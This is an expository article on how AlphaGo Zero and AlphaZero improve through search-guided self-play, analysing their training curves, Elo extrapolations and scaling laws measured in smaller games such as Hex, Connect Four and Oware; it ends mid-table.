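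AlphaZero kept the random noise that AlphaGo Zero added to its priors for exploration, but DeepMind scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. The other search settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go. The simplified loop still worked on the full Go board, where AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

AlphaZero's training used most of its hardware to produce games, with 5,000 first-generation TPUs generating self-play and 64 second-generation TPUs training the networks. The chips differ, so the ratio isn't an exact measure of compute. Self-play needs so much hardware because the search evaluates the network many times to produce each training example, so any compute added to extend training would go mostly to search.

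### Why search improves the network

Silver and colleagues describe the loop as an approximate form of policy iteration, a method from the 1960s. It alternates between working out how well the current policy does from each position and changing the policy to choose better moves. In a game small enough to list every position, each round is guaranteed to produce a policy at least as good as the last, and progress stops only at perfect play. The guarantee doesn't hold for AlphaGo Zero, because Go is so large that the program examines only a tiny share of positions, and its network can only approximate what the search finds. Silver and colleagues accordingly write that the search "usually" selects much stronger moves than the network alone.

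Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed almost the same algorithm, and their work provides the clearest small-scale evidence that the cycle works. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, they call it Expert Iteration. The search is the expert, and the network is the apprentice that imitates it. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, which in their tests was nine cells wide.

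The researchers first trained a network on moves from an ordinary tree search without a network. After 400,000 examples, the network alone played as well as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games. They then used the network to guide a new search, which beat the original search in 97% of games. The network made the search about half as fast, but its guidance helped far more than extra simulations did. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the undoubled version.

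Anthony and colleagues also compared training a network on the full distribution of the search's visits with training it only on the move the search chose. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on visit counts was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, their visit counts are similar, so the network is penalized little for confusing them. Training can then focus more on positions where one move is clearly better. The visit counts also keep information about the second- and third-best moves, which the next search can use.

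Later networks playing without search were stronger than complete search programs from earlier in the run. With search, the final program won 59% of its games against MoHex, a champion Hex program, even when MoHex ran ten times as many simulations. The learning curves had not levelled off when Anthony and colleagues stopped training. Their run used roughly 100,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's.

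When training begins, the policy and the value estimates are both random. Jang told Dwarkesh that in this early phase the network mainly learns to predict who will win. Finished games supply correct results, and positions near the end are the easiest to judge. Once the network can evaluate those, the search can use its evaluations to judge earlier positions, and the moves the search chooses start to become useful. Positions in the middle of the game take longest to learn because the winner is hardest to predict.

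### Why training was stable

The smooth training surprised many researchers. A program that learns only from games against itself can forget how to handle positions it no longer reaches, or cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always learns to beat its previous version would switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning every match against that version without getting any better. The 2016 program reduced this risk by playing against a pool of its older versions, but AlphaGo Zero had no such pool.

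When a participant in the 2017 question session asked how DeepMind had avoided these problems, Silver credited the search. The search greatly improves the policy before each update, and the network then learns from the improved policy through simple, gradual adjustments. Silver said this seemed much more stable than methods that make many small changes directly to the policy and can lose earlier improvements. The participant objected that the paper contained only a brief claim and no experiment comparing self-play with and without search.

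Anthony joined the same session and had better evidence, because he had run nearly the same algorithm without several of AlphaGo Zero's features. Training remained stable when he:

- rebuilt the training data from scratch in every round, whereas AlphaGo Zero replaced only 5% of its stored games with each new batch
- left out the random noise that AlphaGo Zero added to its priors
- left out rotations and reflections of the board

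So none of these features can be necessary for stability, at least in small-board Hex. His removal of the noise is weaker evidence than it sounds, because another term in his search formula made the search visit every available move at least once. The 55% test isn't essential either, since Anthony and colleagues never used one and AlphaZero trained without one at full scale.

Anthony's own explanation is that lookahead search helps with two problems in self-play. The first is that a network can forget how to respond to unusual moves if its training games stop containing them. The search considers many plausible moves, including ones that neither side plays, so an opponent trying to reach unfamiliar positions usually has to play some moves that the search has already learned to punish. The second is that a program can learn to steer the game towards a position that its opponent, a copy of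 itself, plays badly. Without lookahead, the network learns to aim for that position before it learns to defend it. The search examines the position as soon as the program starts heading there, so it can find the better defence first.

Anthony offered this as his best explanation and had not tested it by removing one part at a time. The closest test is the Hex paper's comparison of Expert Iteration with the policy gradient method from 2016. Both started from the same network, and neither used a value network. Over five runs each, Expert Iteration learned faster, reached a higher level and improved in every round. This supports the view that search makes self-play better and more reliable, but the methods differ in more than search, so the comparison can't confirm either part of the explanation. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) later applied Expert Iteration with lookahead that builds no tree,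 so the tree may not be essential.

Stability in this sense means that ratings rise without collapsing. The program can still have weaknesses, and later researchers found exploitable ones in programs trained this way.

### What could halt the loop

According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how much stronger the search is than the network guiding it, and on how closely the next network can match the search. Progress ends if the search is no longer stronger than the network, or if the network can't match the search any more closely.

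A network that is too small eventually can't learn the better moves that the search still finds. It uses the same weights for every position, so at some point correcting its play in one kind of position makes it worse in another. More games wouldn't help at that point, but a larger network could.

Too little exploration can stop the search from finding better moves. In the worked example, C received no visits in ten simulations, and training cut its prior from 10% to 9%. The search would not have tried C until the 33rd simulation. If C were the best move, a search of ten simulations would never correct the network's misjudgment, and each round of training would make C less likely to get a visit.

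AlphaGo Zero dealt with this by adding noise to the priors at the start of each search:

P = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × η

The noise η consists of random shares that add up to one, and with DeepMind's settings a few moves receive most of it. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of only 0.01%, and it gets a 10% share of the noise. Its prior rises to about 2.5%, which is enough for a search of 1,600 simulations to investigate it. If the move turns out badly, the search can still reject it. Silver said the right kind of exploration was important in practice for avoiding local optima, which are ways of playing that no small change improves, even though a very different way would be better.

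The number of simulations matters too, because training on a search with too few can make the network worse. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give an example with three moves. The policy assigns them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but only the last one wins, so their values are 0, 0 and 1. Following the policy gives an average value of 0.2. A search with two simulations that examines the two most probable moves finds only losing ones, so its average is 0. Adding noise doesn't reliably fix this, because it can also worsen a policy that was already perfect.

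Their solution adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's probability and examines the moves with the highest totals. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the move with the highest total a fair draw from the original policy. The search always examines that move, then chooses among the examined moves by adding a bonus for value to the same totals, so it switches to another move only if that move has a higher value. If the values are correct, the result can't be worse on average than the original policy. In the three-move example, the winning move is among the two examined about 49% of the time, so a search that gives enough weight to value would raise the average from 0.2 to about 0.49.

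Danihelka and colleagues tested this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches using learned predictions of its moves' effects instead of the rules. On a nine-by-nine Go board, MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full-size board, with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded the original. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600, so too few simulations were unlikely to be a serious problem for it.

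Even a long search can mislead the network if the value estimates are wrong. Jang told Dwarkesh that if a program resigns most of its lost games, it may stop seeing positions from the end of the game and lose the ability to evaluate them. The errors then spread back through the search tree, and the search recommends worse moves than the policy it started from. Playing some games to the end helps prevent this. Trudeau (2023) also notes, in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, that AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position, and that its value estimates are only as good as its experience of the kinds of positions that come up in a search.

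If play were perfect, π and p would be the same and the network would have nothing left to learn from the search. The same would happen if the search and the network shared a mistake that neither could detect. In the question session, Anthony asked whether the search's advantage over the network ever shrank during training. Silver discussed Anthony's paper in his reply but did not answer the question.

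The AlphaGo Zero paper reports that, at the end of the 40-day run, the network playing without search was rated more than 2,000 Elo points below the same network using search for five seconds a move. Search was still finding much better moves than the network could choose alone, so self-play had not run out of better moves for the network to copy. The measurement can't show how much more of that advantage a 40-block network could learn.

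## What the training curves showed when the run ended

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch and published a curve of rating against time for each run. It rated successive versions of the program by playing them against one another, at about 0.4 seconds per move, and against older programs with known ratings. The claim about compute is based on the second run.

| | 3-day run | 40-day run |
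|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the network | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Games per day | 1.6 million | 0.7 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Positions used in training | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Final match | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

A 40-block network needs about twice as much compute per position as a 20-block one. The second run also played about six times as many games, so its self-play used roughly twelve times as much compute.

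### The 3-day run

For comparison, DeepMind trained an identical network to copy moves from human games. That network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Seoul match and won all 100 games.

Silver and colleagues give no final rating for this run in the text of their paper. The World Economic Forum put it at "more than 4,000". Judging by the match, it was probably above 4,300, unless the long match games suited the program better than the fast games used for the ratings. At exactly 4,000, AlphaGo Zero would have led AlphaGo Lee by 261 points and lost about 18 games in 100. Even with a 600-point lead, it would have won every game only about 4% of the time.

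AlphaGo Zero's style of play was still changing late in the run. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights at once. At 47 hours its most common corner sequence was one that professionals also play, but later it played a variation of its own more often. Such changes don't prove that a program is getting stronger. Silver said that even very late in training it experimented with an unusual corner opening, then quickly went back to its normal one.

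### Ratings after 40 days

DeepMind rated the finished 40-day program in a separate tournament at five seconds a move.

| Program | Elo rating | Points below AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 | – |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 327 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 1,446 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 2,041 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 | 2,130 |

The raw network, which chose moves without looking any moves ahead, was only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

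AlphaGo Zero won 89 of its 100 games against AlphaGo Master, close to the 87 expected from their ratings. Winning 89 games corresponds to a rating gap of 363 points, but 100 games leave a wide margin of error, and the result is compatible with any gap between about 255 and 470. The match confirms that AlphaGo Zero was clearly the stronger program but gives only a rough idea of how much stronger.

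The 1,119-point Elo gap between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Lee is hard to check. At that gap, AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 630, so measuring the difference directly would take thousands of games. Self-play training may also have inflated the gaps between versions, and every rating above AlphaGo Lee's depends only on games between programs.

### The shape of the 40-day curve

The AlphaGo Zero paper has a graph of the 40-day run but no table of the values behind it. The times at which the program passed its predecessors give a rough idea of those values. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* (2017) reports that it beat AlphaGo Lee after three days and AlphaGo Master after 21, and Discover Magazine's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* also gives 21 days for Master.

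Combined with the tournament ratings, those dates divide the run into three parts:

- **Days 0 to 3:** AlphaGo Zero went from random play to 3,739.
- **Days 3 to 21:** It gained 1,119 points, or about 62 a day.
- **Days 21 to 40:** It gained 327 points, or about 17 a day.

These figures are approximate. The three-day mark may belong to the shorter run, since DeepMind held the 100–0 match at that point. The final gain of 327 points may also be too high, because the curve came from games at 0.4 seconds a move and the rating of 5,185 from games at five seconds. Some of the gain could reflect the extra time per move instead of further training.

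According to one reader on an online Go forum, the curve in the animated version of the graph that Silver and Hassabis had published began to bend at about AlphaGo Lee's level, and progress was "quite slow" after about day 15. The curve also had two fairly sharp jumps, near days 33 and 36, so the program was still making visible gains in the last ten days.

Another forum member suggested that the jumps came from changes to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Researchers often start with large steps to learn quickly, then switch to small ones to refine the network. Each cut in the rate tends to produce a sudden improvement. But according to the AlphaGo Zero paper, DeepMind cut the rate by a factor of ten after 400,000 steps and again after 600,000, then left it alone. If the 40-day run trained at a steady pace, those cuts came around days 5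 and 8. Unless DeepMind departed from its schedule, something else caused the later jumps.

The network spent about 80% of its training steps at the lowest learning rate. A low rate can slow learning even when there is plenty left to learn, so the curve's gentle slope after day 15 may partly reflect DeepMind's learning-rate schedule.

### Flat against days, steady against doublings

A curve can look nearly flat when the horizontal axis shows days and still be rising steadily by another measure. Suppose that a program gains the same number of points, b, each time its total training time doubles. Its rating on day t is then:

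R(t) = R(40) + b × log₂(t/40)

AlphaGo Zero gained about 399 points per doubling of training time from day 3 to day 21 (2.81 doublings), and about 352 per doubling from day 21 to day 40 (0.93 doublings). Between the two periods, the gain per day fell by nearly three quarters, but the gain per doubling fell by only about an eighth.

If the law held exactly, days 40 to 80 would add about 350 points, as days 20 to 40 did. The day-80 program would score 88% against the day-40 program. Days 80 to 160 would add the same amount. The gain per day would keep shrinking, from about 13 points around day 40 to 6 around day 80, but would never reach zero.

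Unfortunately, a curve that is about to level off fits the same numbers. This one approaches a ceiling of 5,303 and passes through all three landmarks:

R(t) = 5,303 − 1,928 × e^(−t/14.3)

The next table compares it with a logarithmic curve that passes through the ratings on days 21 and 40 and gains 352 points per doubling.

| Day | Steady gain per doubling | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4,858 | 4,858 |
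| 30 | 5,039 | 5,066 |
| 40 | 5,185 | 5,185 |
| 80 | 5,537 | 5,296 |
| 160 | 5,889 | 5,303 |

On day 30 the two curves are 27 points apart. That lead corresponds to an expected score of 54% and would be almost invisible on a graph covering several thousand points. Both curves gain between about 120 and 150 points over the next ten days and are still rising on day 40. By day 80 they are 241 points apart. One curve gains more than 700 points between days 40 and 160, while the other gains fewer than 120 after day 40, however long it continues.

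The uncertain three-day mark makes it even harder to choose between them. If the 40-block program passed AlphaGo Lee on day 2, it gained about 330 points per doubling up to day 21, and progress then sped up slightly. If it passed AlphaGo Lee on day 5, it gained about 540 per doubling over that stretch, and progress then slowed a great deal. The late jumps are weak evidence against a smooth approach to a ceiling, since there are only two and both come from a single run. Researchers normally establish a scaling law, a measured formula that relates performance to compute, by comparing many runs of different sizes.

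The published curve ends on day 40. DeepMind has released no rating, match or graph for this program from any later point in training, so any claim about its strength beyond day 40 is an extrapolation.

### From 20 blocks to 40

The 40-day run started again from random weights rather than continuing the 3-day run. Besides training for longer, DeepMind changed the network, retuned the search settings and added a transposition table, which lets the search recognise a position it has already reached through a different order of moves. The difference in final strength between the two runs therefore reflects the combined effect of at least four changes.

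In the 2017 question session, a participant asked how DeepMind had known to move to 40 blocks, and whether something had suggested that the 20-block network "was hitting a ceiling". Julian Schrittwieser, a lead author on the AlphaGo Zero paper, answered other parts of the message but not this one. The paper describes the second run as a larger network trained for longer, but gives no reason for the change.

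A 20-block network trained for 40 days would have shown how much the extra size mattered, but DeepMind published no such run. The end of the 3-day curve is a poor substitute because DeepMind last cut the learning rate about 62 hours into that run, so any flattening in the final ten hours could have come from the small training steps instead of the size of the network.

The paper compares how well the two finished networks predicted professional human games. The 40-block network picked the human's move 51.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the 20-block one. It was slightly worse at predicting who won, with a mean squared error of 0.180 against 0.177. A network trained only to copy human games picked the human's move more often than either (54.3%), although AlphaGo Zero had overtaken a program built on such a network within a day of training. Predicting human games is evidently a poor guide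 to strength at this level, so these figures can't show whether 20 blocks were enough.

The time each program took to pass AlphaGo Lee is a little more informative. The 20-block program took 36 hours, or about 2.4 million games at its average rate. If the 40-block program took three days, it needed about 2.2 million games. Up to that point, the larger network would have learned about as much from each game as the smaller one, but played games at about half the rate. Any large advantage from the extra blocks must have appeared later, when the network had harder things to learn.

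AlphaZero provides some indirect evidence that the 3-day program had not reached its limit. AlphaZero used the same type of network and beat that program by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo points, after training on about twice as many positions. Silver and colleagues don't give AlphaZero's number of blocks in their 2017 preprint. If it was also 20, a network of that size could improve beyond the 3-day program's level, though not by much in this case.

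### AlphaZero's curves in Go, chess and shogi

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, on the 5,000 self-play TPUs described earlier. Each run had 700,000 training steps, with 4,096 positions per step, and used 800 simulations per move, half as many as AlphaGo Zero. The table gives the results Silver and colleagues reported in 2017. Each final match lasted 100 games.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Passed an earlier program | Final match |
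|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish, after 300,000 steps (4 hours) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, after 110,000 steps (under 2 hours) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Lee, after 165,000 steps (8 hours) | 60 wins, 40 losses against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi. Because they stayed the same while AlphaZero trained, the final matches give a rough measure of how much AlphaZero improved after passing them.

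In chess, AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish, counting each draw as half a win. That is a lead of about 100 Elo points, so the last 400,000 steps, more than half of the training, added only about 100 points. The true gain may be even smaller, because the curve came from games at one second a move and the match from games at one minute a move, and AlphaZero benefited more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. The chess curve must therefore have been close to flat for much of the run.

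In shogi, AlphaZero finished about 400 points above Elmo, 590,000 steps after passing it. In Go, it gained perhaps 670 points or more in the 535,000 steps after it passed AlphaGo Lee. This estimate assumes that the 3-day AlphaGo Zero was at least 600 points above AlphaGo Lee, as its 100–0 win suggests. With the same method and number of training steps, AlphaZero therefore levelled off much earlier in chess than in Go.

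Draws explain part of the difference. Silver and colleagues note that draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess, because a stronger player gains few points if most of its games are drawn. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report a longer match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. It won 96% of the decisive games, but its overall score of 57% corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. A flat chess curve can therefore mean either that the program has stopped learning or that its opponent can still draw against better play.

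The 2018 results appeared in a revised *Science* paper, which gwern's *AlphaZero* quotes at length. For that version, DeepMind trained the Go program for 13 days, about nine times as long as in 2017, but again for 700,000 steps. The new program passed AlphaGo Lee after only 74,000 steps, but those steps took 30 hours. It probably played many more games per step, so its network trained on fresher and more varied positions.

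The 13-day program won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, almost the same as the 60% from 2017. Silver and colleagues don't specify in the announcement which version of AlphaGo Zero it played. If it was again the 3-day version, nine times as much training time brought no measurable gain, although a 100-game match like the one in 2017 can easily be off by five percentage points and the time limits were different. If it was the 40-day version, the gain was very large.

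According to the passage that gwern quotes, AlphaZero reached similar performance in all of DeepMind's independent runs, so its strength is unlikely to have depended on lucky starting weights. DeepMind has not reported repeating AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. In a footnote to the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero ultimately trained for 100 times as long as AlphaZero needed to pass AlphaGo Lee, and that the preprint did not reproduce that effort. The late part of the 40-day curve, including the jumps near days 33 and 36, therefore comes from a single run.

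## How playing strength grows with training and search compute

DeepMind published too few Go runs to establish a scaling law. Other researchers therefore trained hundreds of small AlphaZero-style programs on simpler games, where each run needed little compute and they could use a solver or a strong conventional program to measure how close the result was to perfect play. In the games where training went smoothly, each tenfold increase in compute raised the Elo rating by about the same amount, until the programs played almost perfectly.

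### Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strength

Elo ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive number called its strength, γ. The expected score of player A against player B is:

expected score = γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B))

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a game between two players to a lottery. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to its strength, and a single draw decides the game. A player with three tickets beats a player with one ticket 75% of the time.

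The Elo rating is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

rating = 400 × log₁₀ γ

A lead of 400 points therefore means ten times the strength. Suppose now that a program gains b points each time its compute, C, increases tenfold. Its rating is b × log₁₀ C plus a constant, and converting that back to strength gives:

γ ∝ C^α, with α = b/400

This is a power law. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) pointed out that researchers had sometimes overlooked power laws in game-playing programs because these laws appear as straight lines when playing strength is measured in Elo.

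### Hex on boards of different sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), the first of these studies, used Hex, which suits the purpose because it has no draws and works on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from three to nine cells wide and plotted the best rating that any of them reached with a given amount of training compute. The rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute until it plateaued. Games against MoHex, the champion Hex program, confirmed that the programs on the plateau had reached perfect play.

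Larger boards shifted the line without changing its slope much. Each extra cell of width required about seven times as much compute to reach the same performance relative to perfect play. With compute held fixed, each extra cell lowered performance by about 420 Elo points. The pattern was regular enough for Jones to predict results on larger boards from experiments on smaller ones.

A gain of 500 points per tenfold increase corresponds to α = 1.25. A program with ten times its opponent's compute then has about 18 times the strength (10^1.25) and an expected score of 18/19, or 95%. With twice the compute, its expected score is 70%.

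Jones noticed that these results resemble a simple game. Each player draws random numbers, as many as its compute allows, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws ten numbers and the other draws one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins ten times in eleven. Strength in this game equals the number of draws, which makes α exactly 1 and the slope exactly 400 points per tenfold increase. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *When Agents Slow Down* that keeping the best of many independent attempts gains 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in attempts, whatever continuous distribution the scores come from.

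Ratings in Hex grew slightly faster than that result implies for blind repetition, so either each part of the training must have made later parts more productive, or larger networks must have used the compute better. The comparison is loose because a Hex program doesn't win by producing one best attempt.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros varied network size and training compute separately, whereas Jones had varied them together. They chose Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, and Pentago, where players try to line up five and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Connect Four allows at most seven moves per turn and Pentago up to 288, so a law that held in both would be unlikely to depend on the number of available moves.

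The networks were tiny, with between 4 and 256 artificial neurons in each layer. Neumann and Gros trained each configuration six times from different random weights, then played the resulting programs against one another, 1,326 of them in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. They calculated training compute by multiplying four numbers:

compute = training steps × new positions per step × simulations per position × compute per network evaluation

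The formula leaves out the compute used to update the weights, which was negligible compared with the compute used for self-play. The network evaluated about 2,000 positions during self-play for each position it used in an update.

When Neumann and Gros trained every network until further training added little, ratings rose by about 350 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, the network's adjustable numbers. When they took the best network for each compute budget, ratings rose by about 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Each figure was almost the same in both games.

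The ratings stopped rising only when the programs came close to perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within ten Elo points of a program that solves every position exactly, which means an expected score of at least 48.6% against it. Perfect play in full Pentago is harder to reproduce during a match, so Neumann and Gros used a benchmark player that took its first moves from a four-terabyte database of solved positions. The largest networks approached that player's level too.

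They also checked whether self-play ratings had exaggerated the trend. They made weakened versions of the Connect Four solver that picked inferior moves with some probability, and rated each network only by its games against solvers. The relation between network size and playing strength hardly changed. In this game at least, networks that became better at beating each other also became better against an unrelated opponent, though the weakened solvers all shared one style of play.

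The next table converts the measured slopes into expected scores. It includes the same study's slope for Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. That slope is less certain because the largest networks failed to train properly.

| Game | Elo gain from ten times the compute | α | Score against a program with half the compute | Score against a program with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
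| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |
| Drawing random numbers | 400 | 1.00 | 67% | 91% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware | 148 | 0.37 | 56% | 70% |

Ten times the compute therefore gives anything from a modest advantage to near-certain victory, depending on the game. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain why strength rose so much more steeply with compute in Hex than in their own games. They suggest that the difference could come from the games themselves or from the networks, since Jones made his larger networks both deeper and wider, while they only made theirs wider.

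### A larger network or a longer run

Someone with ten times the compute can train the same network for longer or train a larger one. The two laws together determine the best split. Strength grows as C^0.55 along the line of best networks, and the strength of a fully trained network grows as N^0.88, where N is its number of parameters. If the best network for each budget always stops at about the same fraction of its final strength, the two have to grow together, which gives:

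best N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62

With ten times the compute, the best network should be about 4.2 times as large. Each evaluation then takes roughly 4.2 times as much compute, which leaves enough for about 2.4 times as many training steps. The sizes of the best networks in both games closely followed this prediction.

When Neumann and Gros trained a network of fixed size, its playing strength eventually levelled off. Under their scaling law for Connect Four, a network twice as large levels off about 106 Elo points higher. The strength of the best network at each compute budget kept rising until perfect play, because larger networks took over as the budget grew. If Go behaves similarly, training the same 40-block network for more days would eventually have stopped helping, well before perfect play.

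The best network for each compute budget was also still improving when it reached that line. Further training raised its rating, but Neumann and Gros would have produced a stronger program by spending the same compute on a larger network from the start. A curve that is still rising at the end is therefore normal for an efficient run and doesn't mean the run ended too early.

Neumann and Gros compared AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with their line for optimal network size and found both networks far too small for the compute DeepMind had used to train them. If the law carried over, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs in the same time with networks up to a hundred times as large. The lower exponents from Oware also imply that the networks were too small, but by much less. Neumann and Gros cite the long tails of DeepMind's training curves, where ratings improved very little, as a possible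 sign of undersized networks.

The tail of the 40-day curve looks much steeper when plotted against the logarithm of training time, the scale that these laws use. A run gains rating faster than the line of best networks before reaching it and more slowly afterwards. AlphaGo Zero's gain between days 21 and 40 corresponds to nearly 1,200 Elo points per tenfold increase in training time. Even on the curve that levels off at 5,303, the slope on day 40 is about 760 points. Both slopes are steeper than the line of best networks in Hex, let alone Connect Four. They suggest that the 40-block network was not too small for a 40-day run, unless the line is much steeper in Go than in the small games. The question remains open because nobody has published the range of Go runs needed to measure the line, and self-play may have inflated AlphaGo Zero's late gains.

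Smaller networks also have a practical advantage, because they allow more simulations for the same amount of compute. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four program equal compute per move, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell below the trend. With more compute per move, that point came at a larger network size. DeepMind had the same problem in 2016, when its most accurate policy network was too slow to guide the search well.

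### Common positions and games where larger networks did worse

A later study by the same researchers looked for the cause of these laws in the positions that the programs see during training. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position occurred and ranked the positions from most to least common. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, which is best known from the frequencies of words in a language:

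frequency ∝ 1 / rank^a

The exponent a was between about 0.8 and 1.0. With a = 1, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one.

The branching of the game explains most of this. Suppose a game has ten equally likely moves on every turn and no way to reach the same position twice. After one move there are ten possible positions, each occurring in a tenth of games, and after two there are a hundred, each occurring in a hundredth. Each extra move multiplies the number of positions by ten and makes each one a tenth as frequent, so a plot of positions ranked by frequency falls in steps. The rules of real games smooth these steps into a line, even when the programs choose their moves at random.

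Researchers studying language models had already proposed that such a distribution could produce scaling laws. In their model, a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often, and a larger network can learn more of them. Each new skill is needed less often than the last, so it helps less. The networks that Neumann and Gros studied behaved partly as this model predicts. In Connect Four, they predicted the winner most accurately in the most common positions, even though those positions come early in the game and take a conventional solver far longer to work out.

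Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the finished programs chose their moves, which changed both the distribution of positions and the slope relating strength to network size. The distribution and the slope were still linked at low levels of randomness, where the quality of the moves stayed the same, so the link wasn't just the result of worse play. But the relation wasn't the straight line that the language model theory predicts, and the theory's formula for the scaling exponent, a − 1, can't be right for games where a is 1 or less. Neumann and Gros say the laws still lack a full explanation.

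In Oware and Checkers, programs became stronger with larger networks up to a certain size, then weaker. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play doesn't explain the decline. In both games the players remove pieces until few are left, so games that began very differently end in the same small set of positions. These positions are therefore among the most common in training, although they matter little to the result and a short search can usually handle them.

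The larger Oware networks predicted these endings better than smaller networks did, but predicted the openings worse. As the largest network trained, its accuracy on early positions rose and then fell, while its accuracy on late positions kept improving. Neumann and Gros propose that the network forgets openings because its estimates of their value keep changing as play improves. An almost finished game has a stable result, so the network is less likely to forget it. Just removing late moves from training didn't fix the problem, so this explanation may be incomplete.

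Neumann and Gros reported another possible remedy in their 2022 study. Large networks that had failed in the same way on a simple test game trained properly once each new version had to beat the old one before it could generate games. AlphaGo Zero had such a test, but AlphaZero dropped it. The test may be unnecessary in Go, because the board fills up as the game goes on and the number of possible final positions is enormous. Still, the failures show that self-play with more parameters and compute can produce a weaker program, even when stronger play is possible.

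### Spending compute on search

A finished program can also use more compute when it plays. Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's raw network, a ratio of about 210,000 to one in Bradley–Terry strength. DeepMind allowed five seconds a move for that comparison, which was probably enough for 10,000 to 20,000 simulations. This estimate uses the speed Silver and colleagues report for training games and allows for the slower 40-block network. If so, each tenfold increase in simulations added roughly 500 points on average.

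The first simulations contribute more than the average. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, then tested the finished network with different amounts of search against the chess program Stockfish.

| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
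| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the last two gains may not really differ. Draws also limit the gains at the top, since 56 of the 100 games used to calculate the last rating were drawn. Braun ran more simulations in parallel at the two highest settings, which makes each simulation slightly less useful because it starts before the results of the others are available.

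Alsakka (2026), writing on the chess programming forum TalkChess, found a similar pattern with another small network. The first 800 simulations added 286 points. Each doubling after that added about 55 points, with no sign of levelling off at 12,800 simulations. That is about 180 points per tenfold increase, close to the gain from 1,000 to 10,000 simulations in Braun's table.

Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex. For a given playing strength, ten times as much training compute reduced the search needed by a factor of about 15. A program that needs 1,500 simulations per move would need 100 after ten times as much training, and about seven after a hundred times as much. The trade-off ends when the search examines a single position.

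At this rate, and with a slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in training, ten times as much search adds about 425 points. A tenfold increase in search therefore improved play in Hex almost as much as a tenfold increase in training. A developer trains a program once but runs search on every move, so adding search takes less compute when preparing for one important match, while adding training takes less for a program that will play millions of games.

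If the Hex rate applied to AlphaGo Zero, its raw network, playing without search, would have needed at least 2,500 times as much training to match the full program. A 40-block network might be too small to reach that strength with any amount of training. The need for so much extra training may explain why DeepMind kept search in the finished program, even though the network had been learning from searches for 40 days.

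### The same progress on different scales

Continued improvement looks more impressive on some scales than on others. The next table shows a program that starts as strong as its opponent and improves at the Connect Four rate, while the opponent's strength stays fixed.

| Compute | Win rate | Elo lead | Strength relative to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 78.0% | 220 | 3.5 |
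| 100 | 92.6% | 440 | 12.6 |
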